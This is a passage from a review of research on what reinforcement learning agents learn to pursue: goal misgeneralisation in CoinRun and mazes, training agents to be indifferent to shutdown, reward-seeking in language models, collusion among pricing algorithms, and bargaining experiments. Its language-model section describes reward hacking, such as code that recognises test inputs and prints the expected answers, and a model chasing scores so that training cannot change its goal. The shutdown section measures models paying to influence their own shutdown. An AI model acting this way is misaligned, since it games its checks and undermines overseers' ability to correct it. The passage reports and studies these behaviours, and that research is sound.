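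Langosco and colleagues also looked at the critic, a second network that estimates future return and helps to train the policy. It is the nearest thing in such a system to a stored utility function. In 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that acted on it would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through. Training had therefore produced different proxies in the critic and the policy, and anyone who used the critic's estimates to predict the policy's behaviour would have been wrong.

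In a second game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, and twice as many keys as chests during testing. In testing, the agents made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of the keys. They behaved as if keys had value in themselves, rather than only as a means to open chests.

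To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, the researchers compared the hypothesis that an agent moving through a grid was heading for some square with the hypothesis that it was following an arbitrary program. With equal starting odds, the probability that the agent was goal-directed was over 99.9 per cent for a path to the place where the goal used to be and 7 per cent for a path that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes intractable outside small grids.

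These experiments can show that an agent does not pursue the coin. They can't entirely rule out that it pursues reward and wrongly believes that the end of the level provides it, since such an agent would run right, just as one that pursues the proxy would. The proxy is still the more natural explanation, because these networks chose their actions from the pixels on the screen and never received the reward as an input.

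### Inside a maze-solving network

In another of these experiments, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse often went to the corner anyway. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network trained this way, which had 3.5 million parameters. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner diverged at some square. A simple statistical model that used only three distances correctly predicted whether the network would go to the cheese or the corner 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

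The effect of one of those distances is hard to reconcile with a simple utility function over outcomes. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. Straight-line distance through walls affects neither the effort needed to reach the cheese nor its value. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the goal, much as one would expect from shard theory. But the network may be bad at measuring routes and use straight-line distance as a rough estimate. It could then have fixed goals and faulty beliefs about distance, and researchers could not distinguish the two explanations using the behavioural data.

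Mini and colleagues also looked for the goal inside the network. About halfway through, the network processes the image in 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. They inspected the channels visually, and 11 seemed to track the cheese. To test this, they replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers from another maze. The most likely move at the deciding square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

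Researchers could even redirect the mouse by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The mouse then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though it was harder to steer to targets far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese redirected the mouse better than editing all 11 channels that tracked the cheese, so the network must also have tracked it in other ways.

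The experiment provides evidence that the network represents the cheese's location and uses it to choose moves. It did not test whether the network also represents reward.

### Preferences left by a training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether reinforcement learning agents have anything like consistent preferences. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents had the same target throughout, and the other 96 had a second stage of training, usually with a different target. The researchers then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first. The training reward had never required the agents to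 choose between objects.

Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that an agent's choice between two objects followed the softmax rule. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73 per cent of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. So a single list of utilities, different from the list of rewards, describes these agents fairly well in situations they had never met. The test is lenient because it checks only which object an agent chose more often, not how much more often. It also does not check whether the ranking would stay the same if one object were further away.

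After the second stage of training, the agents still favored features of the first target, even when those features no longer earned any reward. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second target. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. Someone who knew only the most recent reward would therefore have mispredicted many of the agents' choices.

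The two-weight program suggests why old values block new ones. The average size of its updates is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability of the rewarded action. This is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent but about 0.02 when p is 98 per cent. An agent that already reaches its new target because of the target's shape therefore learns little about its colour. Brown and Young built a forecasting method on a similar idea. It represents an agent by a few hidden variables and simulates how training would change them. The method predicted the agents' choices well from their training histories alone.

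Which feature becomes the proxy is harder to predict from first principles. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But in an earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, agents that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

### Training an agent to have gaps in its preferences

Thornley's proposal for agents that do not resist being switched off requires them to care what happens in a run of a given length but have no preference between runs of different lengths. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

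They trained simple agents in small grids with coins of different values. In one grid, a run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best available coin is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. A conventional reward would teach the agent to press the button every time. Thornley and colleagues instead had the agent repeat the same grid several times, and they reduced the reward for run lengths it had already chosen often. In run i, a coin of value c earns

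$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

Here N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two runs, and the agent always takes the best coin available. The first run earns 1 whatever its length. In the second, repeating the same length earns 0.949 and switching earns 1.054. An agent that always chooses the shorter length earns 1.949 in total, while one that chooses each length with probability 0.5 earns 2.001 on average. Strict alternation would earn more, but it is impossible because the agent can't tell the first run from the second. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected return chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible within each.

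The agents learned to do both, and training them to collect coins effectively did not take many more runs than usual. Their random choice reflects more than indifference. If the engineer doubles the value of every coin in the long runs, c/m stays the same and the best policy still presses the button half the time, whereas an indifferent agent would then always press it. Yet over the whole series of runs, the agent simply maximises expected return. Whether its preferences are complete therefore depends on whether one treats a single run or the whole series as the outcome.

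Thornley and colleagues argue that, under some further conditions, an agent with these preferences would never accept a loss to change the odds of different run lengths. They are responding to the concern that an agent that chooses at random whether to press the button might also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. They reply that in the real world an agent chooses only the odds of different run lengths, never a length for certain.

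Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and language models. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the networks came close to the best possible scores in grids, both for collecting coins and for choosing evenly between lengths. Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then gave them a new kind of problem in which they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. The figures in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* are:

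| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after | Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 and 0.30 | 0.59 and 0.01 |
| Llama | 0.42 and 0.23 | 0.53 and 0.00 |

The training clearly carried over to the new problem, but only partly, because an agent with exactly the intended preferences would never pay. The experiment measures only choices, so it does not show whether the models represent run length as not worth caring about or have merely learned to mix their answers.

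### Language models and their graders

Turner's essay did not cover language models, because he had not worked out how pretraining changes the starting point. Pretraining changes it considerably, because a language model has learned about examiners, test suites and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward, whereas a maze network starts with no concept of reward. Some of the language model's early answers may already involve guesses about what the grader wants, and if those answers score well, training strengthens the guessing. In 2025 Turner acknowledged that he had missed this, and that training on human feedback might well reinforce such thoughts.

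The most common evidence for reward-seeking in language models is reward hacking, which means earning reward through a fault in how the reward is computed. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program may write code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers without sorting anything. This is evidence against a working program being the model's main goal. But its goal may be to pass the tests, which is a learned proxy like reaching the end of the CoinRun level, or it may be to get reward, with passing the tests as a means. The model may also be repeating a trick that worked in training, without any goal beyond the trick.

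If the model's written reasoning mentions the grader, the third possibility becomes less likely, but the model may still pursue reward only as a means to another goal. For example, it could seek high scores to keep training from changing that goal. If an agent neglects its task during a test and tries to find out how the scorer works, that behavior would fit reward-seeking better than pursuit of the task, but an agent that had only learned to investigate scorers would do the same.

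Turner's definition suggests a sharper test, which works like raising the replacement cost in the engine problem. The experimenter tells the coding model that the visible tests no longer count and that the score depends only on the length of the program. A model that pursues working code or passing tests should carry on as before, and only a model that pursues the score should switch to the shortest program it can produce, whether or not it works. The instructions must not ask for a short program, because a model that merely follows instructions would then switch too. The model must also believe what it is told about the scoring, because a reward-seeking model that suspects the experimenter is testing its honesty has a reason to write working code.

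## Simulated markets with learning price-setters

When two competing sellers use learning programs and both programs keep prices high, it can be hard to tell why from the prices alone. Each program may have learned that a price cut brings retaliation, or neither may have learned what a price cut would earn. Only the first case resembles a cartel. Economists have studied the difference mostly in simulated markets, where they can stop the learning, change a single price and watch what happens next.

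### Two Q-learners and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built the market that many later studies use. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make, and both set their prices at the same moment in every period. Firm i sells the quantity

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

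This is the logit formula from models of human choice, applied to buyers who can take either product or neither. The 2 measures the quality of the products. The 0.25 works like a temperature, and lowering it would make buyers more sensitive to price differences. Each program's reward is its firm's profit, $(p_i-1)\,q_i$.

If only the current period mattered, the Nash equilibrium would be for both firms to charge about 1.473 and earn 0.223 each. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.925 and earn 0.337 from each. But if both firms charge 1.925, either one can raise its profit to 0.41 for one period by cutting its price to 1.66, which lowers the other's profit to 0.20.

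Firms that meet repeatedly can remove the temptation to cut prices. Suppose that after any cut, both firms charge the competitive price for one period and then return to 1.925. The firm that cut its price gains about 0.07 at first but loses about 0.11 in the next period, so the cut is unprofitable if the firm is reasonably patient. A strategy that deters price cuts through such retaliation is called a reward-punishment scheme, and economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by one.

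Calvano and colleagues gave each firm a Q-learning program with a discount factor of 0.95 and a choice of 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each program had 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 action values to learn. The programs had no way to communicate except through these prices, and no prior information about demand. They began by choosing prices at random, and the share of random choices fell towards zero. Training stopped once neither program's highest-valued price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. This usually took between 400,000 and several million periods.

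The programs nearly always settled above the competitive price, though rarely as high as the monopoly price. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit, their profits reached 85 per cent in the main experiment of 1,000 sessions, and between 70 and 90 per cent with other learning and exploration rates. Profits were 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

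### The forced price cut

High profits do not prove collusion, because programs that learn badly can also charge too much. In a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, Q-learners restricted their output, which raises prices. They restricted it even more when they had no memory and ignored the future. Fear of retaliation cannot explain that result, because retaliation cannot deter a program that ignores the future.

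Calvano and colleagues therefore tested the learned strategies directly. After training, they forced one program to cut its price for one period, to the level that would maximize its profit in that period. Both programs then followed their learned strategies. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices then climbed back to their previous levels, usually within five to seven periods. When both programs had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program's next price averaged about 1.54. In over 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the program that made it.

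A reward-punishment scheme would produce this pattern, and other results also suggested one. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues considered this hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a stable level. When the programs had no memory, and so could not punish, profits stayed close to the competitive level. In about half of the sessions, each program's strategy was a best response to the other's at the prices they actually charged.

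Profits also fell when the programs discounted the future more heavily, as theory predicts, reaching 16 per cent on the profit scale at a discount factor of 0.35. But they rose slightly at even lower discount factors, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the discount factor also affects how fast the programs learn. If so, weaker deterrence may not be the only reason for the fall in profits.

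### Other explanations for high prices

A program may keep its price high because its estimate of what a lower price would earn is too low. Like the learner that abandons a risky option after two losses, it corrects an estimate only when it tries the action again. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reviews several studies that support this kind of explanation. In one of them, John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had short-sighted programs calculate after each period what every other price would have earned and update all their estimates accordingly, and prices fell to the competitive level.

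Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the slower learners in that study, which update only their estimate for the price they charged, explore mechanically. A program can explore this way by starting with very high estimates and trying each price until its estimate falls. Calvano and colleagues argue that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

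Mistaken estimates can also support one another, which Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. Take the prisoner's dilemma again, with high prices as cooperation (worth 3 to each program) and low prices as defection (worth 1 to each). Suppose the two programs tend to switch prices at about the same time, so their prices usually match. Each program then mostly earns 3 when its price is high and 1 when its price is low. It therefore favours the high price without needing a memory or a threat, although the low price would earn more whatever the other program did.

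Programs that learn in the same way are more likely to switch prices together. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that most of the learning algorithms it tested reached competitive prices. High prices appeared only when all sellers ran the same version of certain algorithms, including Q-learning. The paper also notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is particularly widespread in commercial pricing.

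Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, questioned the use of a forced price cut to test for collusion. They found that a price rise also sets off a price war. Some programs settled on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punished departures from those. An equilibrium strategy can punish any departure, so the finding doesn't rule out deterrence, but a human cartel has no obvious reason to punish a member for raising its price.

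Nicolas Eschenbaum and co-authors proposed that the programs overfit to their training partners. An overfitted program responds well to its training partner's particular behavior but has learned no general way to cooperate or punish.

### Five audits of frozen programs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso combined these tests and added new ones. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market for two million periods each, then turned off learning and exploration so that the programs followed their learned strategies. Their price-based collusion index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The pairs averaged 0.669, a price of about 1.78. Because profits change little near the monopoly price, this corresponds to about 87 per cent on the profit scale, close to the original result. A forced price cut also produced the original pattern, with prices recovering in 98 per cent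 of pairs.

The researchers then carried out five audits:

- They forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other program still cut its price, on average to about 1.51.
- They matched each program with a scripted rival that starts with a high price and switches permanently to the competitive price if anyone undercuts it. Of the 2,048 programs, 1,577 undercut this rival within four periods and never cooperated again.
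- They compared each program's response to its rival's last price with the response that would earn the most in a single period. The average rank correlation was only 0.18, and it ranged from −0.70 to 0.84.
- They traced where prices would go from each of the 225 states. In 914 pairs, every state led to the same resting point or cycle, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance.
- They wrote two punishment rules by hand and stored them in tables of the same size. Both rules worked, so the programs' tables were large enough to hold a punishment rule.

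The forced price cut was also repeated with tables of random values. Prices returned to their starting point in 70 per cent of those trials, taking 14 periods on average, compared with 99 per cent and 5 periods for trained pairs. Training therefore makes the return faster and more reliable, but prices can return without any punishment rule.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that none of the audits finds a punishment mechanism. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a punishment rule would produce several of the same results. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) studies a simpler market in which the most successful Q-learners adopt a rule called win-stay lose-shift. A program with this rule charges the monopoly price of 4 if both firms charged 4 or both charged 1 in the previous period, and otherwise it charges 1. If both firms use the rule, a price cut from 4 is punished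 by one period in which both charge 1, and then both return to 4. Two patient firms that use this rule are in equilibrium.

Yet win-stay lose-shift responds to a price rise the same way it responds to a cut. It does not play the single-period best response, and two programs that use it return to a price of 4 from every state. Among the audits, only the test against the scripted rival would distinguish it from the trained programs, because win-stay lose-shift would keep charging 4 against that rival.

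### New partners

A program that has learned a general rule for cooperating and punishing should be able to use it with a new partner. Calvano and colleagues paired their trained programs with new partners and left learning switched on. Profits fell from 85 to about 20 per cent on their scale, then partly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. When Eschenbaum and co-authors re-matched programs with learning switched off and 20 prices to choose from, the programs charged the competitive price on average.

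Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with their frozen programs, using 2,000 random matchings between separate training runs. The collusion index fell by 80 per cent, from 0.669 to 0.134. An index of 0.134 corresponds to a price of about 1.53, or roughly 22 per cent on the profit scale, which agrees well with the earlier experiment. Programs from pairs that had settled on the same price scored only 0.138 when matched with each other, so a difference in learned prices does not fully explain the drop.

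The researchers infer that collusion in this market is a convention of the pair and not a strategy that either program has. The result shows that the behaviour is specific to the pair, but the original partners may still have been deterring each other, because an equilibrium is always a property of a combination of strategies. Two programs might both punish departures from 1.78 and still fail to cooperate if one ends a price war by raising its price in steps that the other treats as new departures.

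The outcome also depends on what the programs can observe. Eschenbaum and co-authors found that collusion survived re-matching if each program's state contained only its own last price. Such a program can't detect that a rival has undercut it, so it can't retaliate. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that high prices can still be stable through what Courthoud calls self-punishment. After a program departs from the high price, its own strategy makes it charge less profitable prices for a while, whatever its rival does. An authority that checked only whether programs respond to competitors' prices would miss this kind of collusion.

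### Which price cuts pay

Deterrence depends on whether a program could earn more by changing its strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated the standard test, which forces a program to cut its price for one period and then returns it to its learned strategy. The cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs, or 92 per cent. On average the program gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards.

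Because the partner was frozen, dynamic programming over the 225 states gave each program's exact best response. Switching to it raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and by up to 93.7 per cent. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best response, and both programs were doing so in only one pair.

A single price cut can earn a firm less than keeping its price high, even when a longer period of low prices would earn it more. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each firm earns 10 per period when both prices are high and 7 when both are low, while a firm that undercuts earns 14 and the other firm earns 5. The rival responds to undercutting with exactly one period of low prices, then raises its price again. A program that cuts its price for one period and then returns to the high price earns 14 and then 5, a total of 19 instead of the 20 it would have earned by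 keeping its price high. If it also keeps its price low during the retaliation, it earns 14 and then 7, a total of 21, and it can repeat this indefinitely.

In dynamic programming, if no single change of action raises an agent's return in any state, no series of changes does either. The standard test checks only cuts from the price at which the programs have settled. In the example, such a cut is unprofitable, but in the next period, when the rival is about to retaliate, a low price earns more than the high price the program would otherwise charge. The standard test does not detect this because, after the cut, the program returns to its learned strategy, including any mistakes in it.

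This difference may also explain why Calvano and colleagues estimated that their programs lost only about 0.2 per cent by not playing a best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that calculation as allowing only one price change at a time, and only in states that the programs reached. When they trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4 per cent, so part of the 17.5 per cent reflects their training procedure. Both figures also apply only to a partner that never adapts.

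The programs did not discover these gains because exploration faded during training. As they made fewer random choices, they mostly visited a small set of states, so their estimates for other states rested on little experience. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore expected more prices to weaken coordination, because the same amount of exploration would have to cover a larger table. With training fixed at two million periods, the index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200. Calvano and colleagues trained until the strategies were stable and still found profits at 70 per cent on their scale with 100 prices, so the effect probably depends on the length and type of training.

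### Faster learners

A million hourly price changes would take over a century, but German petrol stations' margins rose within a couple of years after they adopted pricing software. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) asked whether more modern algorithms learn faster. His programs use soft actor-critic, in which one neural network estimates the long-run value of each price and another learns which prices to choose. The method rewards some randomness along with profit, so the programs keep exploring. Unlike a Q-table, the networks also update their estimates for nearby prices after each observation, and they can choose any price in the range.

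Frick ran 100 simulations of the same market for 50,000 periods each, equivalent to about six years of hourly pricing. Profits ended at about 30 per cent on Calvano's scale, or what two firms would earn if both charged about 1.56. That is above the competitive level but below what the programs would have earned by picking prices at random from the permitted range.

Frick then froze the programs and applied the standard one-period test. The price cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of the tested deviations (95 per cent confidence interval: 30 to 43 per cent). In those cases, the rival typically punished the cut for one period, and both prices then rose gradually. He describes the high prices in these cases as mutual best responses, but a one-period test cannot establish that.

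The share of unprofitable deviations did not rise steadily with training either. It was 41 per cent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, and 29 per cent after 30,000. Cutting a nearly competitive price gains little even without retaliation, so the early figure is weak evidence of punishment. Profitable deviations typically gained hundredths of a percentage point. But Frick averages the gains over 100 periods, so a gain of 0.02 per cent amounts to 2 per cent of one period's profit.

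| Study | Programs | One-period cut unprofitable | Longer deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Q-learning, trained until stable | Over 95% of cases | Five-period cuts led to similar price wars |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Q-learning, 2 million periods | 92% of pairs | Best plan gains 17.5% on average |
| Frick | Soft actor-critic, 50,000 periods | 36% of tested deviations | 83% of the unprofitable cuts stay unprofitable when repeated for five periods |

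The 36 per cent is a share of cases and the 17.5 per cent is an amount of profit, so the two figures do not conflict. Compared with the 36 per cent, the equivalent figure of 92 per cent shows that the slower Q-learners deter simple price cuts much more often. Frick's five-period check covers somewhat longer deviations, but it repeats one fixed price, so the program cannot adjust to its rival's response. Nobody has yet calculated exact best responses against his programs.

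One of his results suggests that neural networks might learn to respond differently to small and large deviations. In the run he examined in detail, prices returned to the high level after a small deviation but settled near the competitive level after a large one. In most of the Q-learning pairs, prices returned to the same level after every disturbance.

### Correct prices and the wrong mechanism

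The assumption that Calvano's programs had reached a collusive equilibrium correctly predicts that prices are above the competitive level, fall as more firms enter, and are almost competitive if the programs have no memory. But it also implies that neither firm could gain by changing its strategy, which was false in 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained. The equilibrium works as an as-if description of prices while the market is undisturbed. It fails when one firm adopts a better program, because it implies that the firm has no reason to abandon the high price.

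Frick mentions a clearer case, in which he used proximal policy optimisation instead of soft actor-critic and profits rose above 80 per cent on the same scale in about 5,000 periods. These programs earned profits similar to those of Calvano's Q-learners, but they charged high prices unconditionally, so a rival could undercut them in every period without retaliation.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that self-confirming equilibrium fits their Q-learners better. In such an equilibrium, each player's beliefs are correct about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would follow an untried action. They offer this as an interpretation and have not proved it, but it would explain how programs can deter a simple price cut and still overlook a profitable plan.

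The mechanism behind high prices matters for competition policy because an authority could test programs one at a time for a punishment rule if each program carried one. If high prices instead depend on what two particular programs learned together, retraining or replacing one of them should lower prices, at least until the new pair adapts. Calvano's re-matched programs took tens of thousands of periods to adapt.

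### People who can delegate to a colluding program

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), Normann, Rulié and colleagues gave people access to a program with a genuine punishment rule, the win-stay lose-shift strategy that Q-learning had produced in the simpler market. The 300 participants played as firms in pairs. Each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers, who would pay at most 4, bought from the cheaper firm or split equally between the two if the prices were the same. Each game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing after every round. Participants played five games with changing partners.

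One hundred participants set all their own prices. Another hundred could let the program set their prices for a whole game. The remaining hundred could get recommendations from the program, which they could override.

Two firms that both delegate earn 120 each per round. A person who undercuts the program earns 180 in one round and, after joining in the punishment, 30 in the next, an average of 105. Full delegation was also the better choice on average, whatever the rival did. Participants earned 120 per round by delegating and 95 by setting their own prices if the rival delegated, and 57 by delegating and 50 by setting their own prices if it did not. They had practised against the program and received information about its past performance. If they cared only about profit, one would expect them all to delegate and prices to stay at 4.

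Between 45 and 86 per cent of participants adopted the program, depending on the game and the group. Adoption was higher when people could override the program, and it declined over time in both groups. In the first game, full delegation raised the average market price from 2.52 to 3.16. By the last game, the market price was 3.12 among participants without access to the program, about 2.7 with full delegation and about 2.2 with recommendations.

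With full delegation, much of the decline came from markets where only one participant had delegated. In 44 of 127 such markets, the other participant undercut the program, charged 1 during the punishment to restore cooperation, and then undercut it again. A participant who follows this cycle exactly averages 105 per round and leaves the delegating rival with 15. Delegators who faced it actually earned 21 per round, compared with 90 in the other markets with one delegator. These low earnings gave them a reason not to delegate again.

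Normann and colleagues argue that the participants who undercut the program wanted to outperform their opponents, even if they earned less themselves. This is plausible because the participants had good information about the program, but the experiment did not measure the motive directly. The example shows that deterrence depends on the other party's utility function. The punishment made undercutting less profitable than cooperation, but someone who would rather earn 105 while the opponent earns 15 than have both earn 120 will undercut anyway.

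Recommendations failed instead because participants often did not follow them. The program recommends a price of 1 during a punishment and returns to 4 only after both firms have charged 1. Participants often charged more than 1 during the punishment, which prolonged it, and less than 4 when the program recommended 4. In markets where only one participant used the program, it recommended punishment for about three rounds at a time on average, instead of one.

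The choice of punishment may matter too. *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* (2025) reports another laboratory experiment, in which sellers could ignore the recommendations they received. Recommendations based on a mild punishment lowered market prices, while those based on a subgame perfect equilibrium led to a wider range of outcomes, including more collusive ones.

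## Bargaining experiments with trained agents

The parties to a bargain earn nothing from each other until both accept the same division, whereas two firms can keep prices high without any agreement. The simplest bargaining experiment is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, and there is no second offer.

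### The ultimatum game in four countries

Under subgame perfection, a responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, because refusing yields nothing. A proposer who knows this offers as little as possible.

*Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) examines data from Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States, where players divided 1,000 tokens in steps of 5. Each person played ten rounds in the same role, against a different opponent each time. In theory, the proposer will demand 995 or 1,000. In the first round, the most common demand was 500 in every country. By the tenth, it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia, but it had risen to 600 in Israel, and demands in Japan peaked at both 550 and 600.

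A dislike of unfair offers could explain this, but in two other games in the same data, people did learn to play equally lopsided equilibria. In one, several buyers (usually nine) bid for an object that was worth the same to all of them. By the tenth round, between nearly 40 and over 70 per cent of bids, depending on the country, were at the highest feasible prices, which left the buyers with almost nothing. In the other, the "best shot" game, the first player chooses how much of a public good to provide, and the second sees this amount before choosing their own. Each player pays for what they provide, and both benefit from the larger amount. In equilibrium, the first player provides nothing and makes $3.70, while the second provides four units and makes $0.42. This was the most common outcome by the tenth round.

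Roth and Erev simulated all three games with their propensity model, in which each payoff adds to the learner's tendency to repeat the action that earned it. The simulated players moved quickly to the equilibrium in the market and best shot games but not in the ultimatum game. When the simulations started from the behaviour observed in each country, the differences between countries grew, much as they had among the real players.

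### Why responders learn too slowly

Suppose the sum is 10, and the proposer offers either 1 or 5. When the responder refuses an offer of 1, it loses 1, while the proposer loses the 5 it would have earned from an even split. Refusals therefore give the proposer a much stronger incentive to raise its offer than they give the responder to accept a low one.

The replicator equation, which describes simple reinforcement learners that take small steps, shows where this leads. Let x be the probability that the proposer makes the low offer and y the probability that the responder would accept it:

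$$\dot x=x(1-x)(9y-5),\qquad \dot y=y(1-y)\,x$$

Low offers benefit the proposer only if the responder accepts them more than five-ninths of the time, or about 56 per cent. Suppose that the proposer starts by making low offers half the time and the responder accepts 30 per cent of them. At first, the proportion of low offers falls more than five times as fast as the acceptance rate rises. Low offers die out when the acceptance rate has reached only 38 per cent. It then stays there because the responder no longer receives the low offers from which it would learn to accept.

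If the responder instead starts by accepting 40 per cent of low offers, the share of low offers falls to 22 per cent and then recovers, because by then the responder accepts them often enough to make them profitable. This pair ends at the subgame perfect outcome. The outcome changes at a starting acceptance rate of about 36 per cent, so a small difference in early behaviour can lead the learners to opposite results.

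The same arithmetic shows why the best shot game is easier to learn. If the second player adds nothing, the first player can earn at most $0.42 by providing the good itself. It earns $3.70 by providing nothing if the second player then supplies four units. Providing nothing is therefore the better choice if the second player does this in more than about 11 per cent of cases, so a few second players that refuse to supply the good won't change what the first player learns.

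A responder that still refuses 62 per cent of low offers seems willing to give up money to punish unfairness, even though its reward consists only of money. An experimenter could test this by pairing it with a program that always offers 1. This responder would gradually learn to accept, while one that actually disliked unfair offers would keep refusing.

Roth and Erev also tried versions of their model that, in the very long run, approach the perfect equilibrium, other equilibria, or none. All of them made similar predictions for the intermediate period, when most of the learning happens, and these predictions matched the human data well. Roth and Erev conclude that this period may be more informative than the eventual resting point, which economists had mostly studied. That emphasis seems right for a program that engineers will freeze after a fixed amount of training.

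### Q-learners that hold out

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, also found even splits among learning programs, but for a different reason. Two Q-learners played the ultimatum game for 100 million rounds, taking turns as proposer. The proposer could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the sum, and the responder chose one of the same three values as the least it would accept. Each program could see both choices from the previous round. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the programs mostly settled on offering and demanding half. Programs that learned fast or discounted the future heavily mostly settled on 0.3.

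In about the first 60,000 rounds, the programs dropped combinations that led to refusals. After that, a responder that was getting 0.3 sometimes began to demand 0.5 and refuse the lower offer. In some runs the proposer gave in and the even split became permanent, while in others the responder went back to accepting 0.3.

Whether a responder gains by holding out depends on the discount factor and how soon the proposer gives in. With fixed roles and a discount factor of 0.9, a responder that gives up 0.3 per round to get 0.5 later gains if the proposer gives in after four refusals or fewer. With a discount factor of 0.5, it loses more from even one refusal than it can gain later. In the Roth–Erev model and the four-country experiment, no responder could gain by holding out because it met a new opponent each time.

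The evidence does not fully support the conclusion by Zheng and colleagues that reinforcement learning is sufficient to explain fairness, without reputation, empathy or other outside influences. The subgame perfect prediction of a minimal offer applies to a single round, whereas two patient players who meet indefinitely have many equilibria, including the even split. The human players played ten rounds with ten strangers. The simulation results also depend heavily on the size of the low offer. Nearly all runs ended in an even split when it was 0.1, but about half did when it was 0.45. The simulated responders refused offers below a fifth of the sum about 80 per cent of the time, while humans refuse them roughly half the time, according to the 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues. They also concede in the review that other models of limited rationality might reproduce the same patterns.

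The Nash bargaining solution gives each side half if both value money in the same way and get nothing without a deal. This matches the most common outcome for patient Q-learners but not the runs that settled on 0.3, and nothing in the programs calculates the solution.

The follow-up study *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gave the programs an explicit fairness bonus whenever both players earned the same amount, and varied its weight relative to money. With no weight on the bonus, about 85 per cent of choices were fair. As the weight rose, proposers began offering half every time. Responders first demanded half more often, then mostly switched to accepting 0.3, and returned to demanding half only when the weight was high.

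Zhang and colleagues call the responders in the middle range "forgiving", but if every offer is already half, a responder earns the same whether its minimum is 0.3 or 0.5. The researchers had strengthened the responder's taste for fairness, yet an observer who judged that taste by the responder's minimum would conclude that it had weakened.

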